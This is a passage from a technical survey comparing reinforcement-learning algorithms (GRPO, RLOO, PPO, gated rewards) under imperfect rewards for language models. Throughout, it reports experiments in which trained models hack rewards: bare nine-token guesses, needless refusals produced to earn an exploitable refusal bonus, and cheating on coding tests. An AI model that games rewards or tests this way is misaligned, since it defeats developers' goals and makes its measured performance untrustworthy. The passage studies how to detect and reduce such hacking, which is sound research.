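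Whether the shortcut counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values brevity as much as correctness, the total reward matches that goal and the shortcut is the right choice. If correctness matters more, the obvious remedy is to put a smaller weight $w$ on the auxiliary reward. The shortcut's average total minus the careful action's is then $(1-\eta)(w-\rho)$, so under Dr.GRPO the careful action wins whenever $w$ is below $\rho$.

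GRPO can cancel this remedy on hard prompts. When no response in a group is correct, the only totals are 0 and $w$, and the division removes $w$ just as it removed $\lambda$ in the ALFWorld experiments. In simulations with $\eta=0$ and $\rho=0.2$, the policy ended up using the shortcut even with a weight of 0.001. Dropping the division therefore helps when the weights already reflect the right priorities, but not when the sum favors the shortcut.

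### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Li and colleagues propose multiplying the rewards instead of adding them. With one auxiliary reward $r_A$ and a primary reward $r_P$, their gated reward is

$$r=r_P\,\frac{1+\lambda r_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer of any length gets 0, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short answer gets 1. In the example above, the average reward is 0.10 for the shortcut and 0.51 for the careful action. They prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the careful action from any starting point if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

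In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems with an auxiliary reward for responses under 200 tokens and no KL penalty. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Algorithm | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | GRPO | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum | GRPO | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum | Dr.GRPO | 0.212 | 9 |
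| Sum | MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | GRPO | 0.213 | 9 |
| Gated | GRPO | 0.581 | 175 |

All four policies trained on a sum of rewards learned to give a bare guess in nine tokens. They still beat the untrained model, probably because the 512-token limit cut off many of that model's answers. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, with a pass@4 of 0.219. Careful long solutions earn nothing under that reward, so training doesn't favor them over a guess. The gated reward kept most of the accuracy of training on correctness alone while shortening responses by 44%.

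One auxiliary reward favored negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With this reward, pass@4 was 0.041 for the sum under GRPO and 0.632 for the gated reward. When the auxiliary reward had a weight of 0.1, pass@4 was 0.616 for the 4-billion-parameter model but ended at 0.040 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues had already used nearly the same remedy. In their mathematics experiments, GRPO and GDPO both reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is twice the gated reward with $\lambda=1$. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1%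 to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from at most 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO. GDPO was more accurate and exceeded the limit less often, so how the algorithm normalizes the rewards can still matter once the objective is sound.

A gate requires someone to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training briefly on each reward alone and measuring how far the policy moves from its starting point, in KL divergence per token. The reward that moves the policy least becomes the anchor, and they call the method trust-anchored gating. The idea is that an exploitable reward tends to push the policy into behavior that the original model almost never showed. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, and correctness became the anchor in every setting they tested.

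The rule assumes that at least one reward has no such shortcut. Li and colleagues also caution that a small divergence does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. In their experiments, the anchor reward came from comparing answers with known solutions or running a program's tests. If the anchor were a reward model instead, a response it overscored would keep the undeserved reward and could also earn the brevity bonus.

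## Experiments comparing PPO, RLOO and GRPO under imperfect rewards

Developers usually choose between whole algorithms, which differ in much more than their baselines. A difference in reward hacking between two of them may also come from the KL penalty, the number of samples or the stopping point. Most published comparisons report proxy reward, accuracy or a language model judge's preferences, and few track a gold score during training.

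### The case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues revived REINFORCE for RLHF by removing PPO's parts one at a time. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogue data only. For each pairing of model and dataset, all methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to about 1,000 test prompts with reference responses. The table gives each policy's win rates in percent, and the last column gives the average response length for Llama on the dialogue data.

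| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that vanilla policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate, but the gaps in their table are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic, so a better baseline does not explain its lead. It differs from PPO by setting $\lambda$ to 1, so that errors in the critic no longer bias the update, and by dropping clipping. In a separate test with Llama, the proxy reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping made little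 difference, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards, and treating the whole response as one action, added 0.3 to 3.0 points. Switching from this setup to RLOO with two responses per prompt added another 3.5 to 9.7 points. RLOO changes the baseline but also generates more responses per training step, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra data.

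PPO training on Llama appears to have gone wrong. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy replied with one short sentence, while the RLOO policies explained the cause and gave advice. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, so short replies were at a disadvantage. A prompt offset that the critic has not learned can shorten responses when $\lambda$ is below 1, but the experiments did not test whether this happened. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO.

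They evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on test prompts. If a policy had begun to exploit the reward model, this rule could select a checkpoint well past the peak in true reward. They did not study this over-optimization, which they list as a limitation. The win rates therefore show that RLOO produced better responses than this version of PPO, but they don't establish that RLOO is less prone to exploiting reward model errors.

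### RLOO and RAFT with noisy rewards

The same paper describes RLOO as robust to reward noise and to the strength of the KL penalty. Both tests compare RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and trains only on the one with the highest reward. Neither test includes PPO.

In the noise test, Ahmadian and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the rewards. The noise-free reward fell for both RLOO and RAFT, but much more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels. If two responses differ in reward by 1 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 3, RAFT trains on the worse response 41% of the time. When the policy is equally likely to give either response, this shrinks RAFT's average update to 19% of its noise-free size. The noise leaves RLOO's average update unchanged, as it would with any valid baseline, so the test shows a weakness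 of RAFT more than a strength of RLOO. It also provides little evidence about reward models that consistently overscore certain responses.

The other test varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a weight of 0.1, RLOO and RAFT ended equally far from the starting policy, but RLOO had a higher reward. At weights of 0.25 to 1, RAFT had a lower reward and also moved further from the starting policy. RLOO therefore gained more proxy reward for the same KL divergence, but this result does not show how much of the gain was real improvement.

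### One exploitable reward, three algorithms

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms by training models on a reward designed to be exploited. The models answered questions about images and had 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was 5 for one exact refusal phrase, 1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Responses of more than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. A much larger model judged the results, counting needless refusals as reward hacking but not correct refusals of risky requests.

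Across the three model sizes, 48% to 53% of responses were hacks after training with GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% after RLOO. With DAPO, a GRPO variant that changes the clipping, sampling and averaging of the loss, the rate was 67.2% for the smallest model and 48.5% and 45.5% for the larger ones. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, but they list only one clipping range, 0.2, in their settings.

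They conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when the reward is unreliable, because dividing by the standard deviation dilutes extreme rewards. Their listed settings for GRPO and RLOO differ only in the advantage formula and in whether the KL penalty is in the loss or the reward. With groups of eight, the leave-one-out baseline only multiplies the advantages by 8/7, so it cannot explain the gap between the two methods. The remaining possible causes are the division by the standard deviation and the placement of the KL penalty.

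Suppose one of eight responses contains the phrase and the others score −1. That response gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. If four of the eight contain the phrase, their advantages are 3.43 and 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore makes the reward two to three times weaker relative to the KL penalty. Differences in length can weaken it further, since an ordinary answer of 115 words scores −11.

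Even so, the penalty was too weak to prevent either method from collapsing in the long run. With a weight of 0.04, the penalty balances the reward only when the log-odds of the phrase have risen by $6/0.04=150$ under RLOO, or by about $\sqrt7/0.04=66$ under GRPO. Either increase would make the phrase almost certain on any prompt where it was not already extremely unlikely. The gap in hacking rates is therefore more likely to reflect how far each policy had moved after two passes through the data than where each would have ended up with more training.

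The results fit this explanation. With the smallest model, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. RLOO's hacking rate was almost the same at all three sizes and matched DAPO's at the smallest size. These similar rates would be expected if the policies refused nearly everything and refusing was correct on the remaining third of the prompts.

### When the ranking reverses

Wang's experiments with household tasks gave the opposite ranking. GRPO collapsed with the added prediction reward, while RLOO and PPO did not. This is the clearest result favoring PPO over GRPO under a faulty reward.

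The size of the exploitable reward can explain the reversal. In the image experiments, the refusal phrase earned 6 points more than most other responses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrank that difference. In the household tasks, the exploitable reward was tiny, and the division enlarged it. So neither GRPO nor RLOO is safer in general.

Models trained with either RLOO or GRPO learn to exploit a loophole that is easy to find. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) mainly used RLOO to train models that exploit loopholes, and a repeat with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trend. On ordinary tasks, the two methods may hardly differ. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3% on three tests of finding items on a computer screen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says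 to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports a larger difference for agents that search the web and learn from AI-generated feedback. Replacing GRPO with RLOO, with the other hyperparameters unchanged, raised performance. Dr.GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, brought no clear gain over GRPO, so that division is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper puts more emphasis on RLOO's use of fresh responses from the current policy. The RLOO agent also wrote more and read more web pages, which may have improved its answers or only raised the scores the grading model gave them.

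*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) compared RLOO with DPO and ORPO, which learn from preference pairs without a reward model. None of the three greatly changed the traits that Llama 3 associated with speakers of African American English. The study did not include PPO, GRPO or a gold reward, so it provides no evidence about the effects of baselines.

### Same algorithm, different rewards

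Yao and colleagues found that changing the reward can affect the hacking rate about as much as switching between RLOO and GRPO. In separate GRPO runs, they tested a reward that mostly checked whether the model refused and one that also compared its answer with a reference. The 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate was 42.6% with the first reward and 25.5% with the second.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports three RLOO runs that started from the same 70-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward model. The starting model scored 62.4 on the Arena Hard benchmark, and the trained models scored 69.8, 80.7 and 87.0. The training prompts also differed between runs, so the reward models' scores may not explain all of the difference. In the PPO experiments in *GRAM-R²* (2025), the gold score fell early in training with several ordinary reward models while the proxy score kept rising.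 The paper's own reward model, which generates reasoning before its judgment, reduced this problem.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a training recipe for a large language model. One peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, while the final version, which used GRPO, kept improving on held-out comparisons. The reward came from a judge model that compared each response with a fixed reference response. To keep the judge's position bias from affecting training, the developers used the same order for all responses to a prompt. This made the bias nearly constant for each prompt, so subtracting GRPO's group mean removes it. The judge's bias toward long answers does not cancel this way, so they subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

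### What else differs between the algorithms

The table lists differences other than the baseline. It describes the usual forms of the algorithms, which many implementations modify.

| Difference | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | How it could affect apparent reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | In the reward, token by token | In the reward, for the whole response | Separate term in the loss | The same weight can hold GRPO closer to the starting policy, or less close |
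| Clipping | Yes | No | Yes | Smaller changes per batch can delay hacking |
| Responses per prompt | Usually one | Two or more | Often eight or more | More data per step speeds up progress on the proxy |
| Credit | Differs between tokens | Same for the whole response | Same for every token | A critic can delay learning of a bonus it does not yet predict |
| Length normalization | Varies | None | Divides each response's loss by its length | Response lengths can change even with an unbiased reward |
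| Tuning | Many settings, including the critic's | Fewer | Fewer | A poorly tuned policy may hack less because it learns less |

The KL penalty can change the results of these comparisons in either direction. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group but does not rescale the penalty, so the same penalty weight may constrain two runs very differently.

A policy trained with a strong KL penalty can avoid hacking because it learns little. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to cheat on coding tests in 49.8% of its responses. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The penalty can also preserve bad behavior that training would have reduced. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made hacks less common than in the starting model, but raising the penalty weight to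 0.3 undid that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

GRPO's length normalization penalizes each token less in a long bad response than in a short one. With an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.0025 in a 400-token response. Long bad responses lose probability more slowly per token, which can look like length bias in the reward model. Among responses with positive advantages, short ones get more reinforcement per token, which counteracts a reward that favors length.

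Readers often can't tell much about a training setup from the algorithm's name. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) lists clipping as one difference between GRPO, which uses it, and RLOO, which doesn't. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes only one update per batch, which reduces Dr.GRPO to plain REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. It also mentions that some recent work omits the KL penalty. The PPO implementation in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) adds normalized advantages, a replay buffer and a penalty on response length. If PPO had a length penalty and GRPO did not, PPO-trained models would probably write shorter responses whatever baseline PPO used.

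Rankings can also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms using the same software and data. On school mathematics with 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO scored highest, at 58.0%, while SimPO, which learns from preference pairs, scored only 38.7%. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, but the GRPO variants were not tested at that size. The differences between algorithms almost disappeared on harder mathematics. Li measured accuracy rather than reward hacking, but comparing reward hacking at a single model size could be just as misleading.

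### Why equal training steps can mislead

A method with less noisy gradients usually raises the proxy reward faster, so reward hacking may also start sooner. This is partly because Adam divides each step by the recent root mean square of the gradient, which includes its noise. If the average gradient is 1 and the noise has a variance of 9, the average step is about 0.32 times its noise-free size. Lowering the variance to 3 raises this to 0.5, so the policy moves 58% faster at the same learning rate.

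Suppose two methods have exactly the same relationship between optimization and gold score, but one moves twice as fast. Let $d$ again be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the gold score follow the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted, here with constants of 1 and 0.4:

$$R(d)=d\,(1-0.4\log d).$$

| Training steps | Fast method: $d$ | Fast method: gold score | Slow method: $d$ | Slow method: gold score |
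|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.45 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 800 | 8 | 1.35 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 0.07 | 6 | 1.70 |

The two methods have the same gold score at every value of $d$, but the fast one looks better after 400 steps and much more prone to reward hacking after 1,200. Stopping the fast method after half as many steps as the other would make their results identical.

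This also affects how to read the results of Yao and colleagues, who compared policies after the same number of passes through the data. It would be better to compare the final GRPO policy with RLOO at the point where their proxy rewards were equal. RLOO probably gave no more needless refusals than GRPO at that point, since this proxy mostly measures how often and how briefly the policy refuses.

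### Comparing at equal KL or equal proxy reward

Researchers often plot reward against KL divergence instead of training steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts a 2022 Anthropic study that found reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Plotting against KL corrects for differences in training speed, but it can favor an inefficient method. Noise makes a policy drift in directions unrelated to the reward, and this drift also counts toward the divergence.

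Suppose a quarter of a noisy method's KL divergence comes from drift that affects neither score. A clean method has no such drift, and its proxy score equals $d$. At any given divergence, the noisy method has the same scores as the clean method at three quarters of that divergence.

| Comparison | Clean method: gold score | Noisy method: gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Both at a KL divergence of 16 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
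| Both at a KL divergence of 64 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| Both at a proxy score of 8 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

At a KL divergence of 64, the noisy method seems more resistant to hacking only because it has optimized the proxy less. Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward removes this advantage. If their gold scores still differ, the method with the lower score either got more of its reward from reward model errors or made responses worse in ways the proxy misses. The proxy reward should be the reward model's score before any KL penalty, rescaling or clipping.

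This choice made a large difference when Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared PPO with best-of-N, which samples N responses from the policy before RL training and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO used far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimization, but the two methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were compared at equal proxy scores.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. It compares this limit with the rewards reached by PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N on summarization and safety tasks, using the best result from many hyperparameter settings for each training method. Best-of-N came close to the limit, though it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the highest divergences. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. These results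 concern the training reward, and the experiments did not measure reward hacking.

Their theory also shows how to predict the effect of a faulty reward before any training. If a policy perfectly maximizes the proxy $\hat r$ minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the change in its true reward on one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\;\frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right).$$

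A developer can estimate the right-hand side by scoring the starting model's responses with both the proxy and a gold model. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels here too. In the email example, where the rude answer gets a length bonus, if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta=1$, the true reward falls by 0.12 while the proxy reward rises by 0.06.

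Repeating the calculation for different values of $\beta$ gives a curve of true reward against KL divergence for a perfect optimizer of the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their limit to measure how inefficient an algorithm is, but with a faulty proxy a policy can be above this curve. At the same KL divergence, an algorithm that is worse at maximizing the proxy may achieve a higher true reward.
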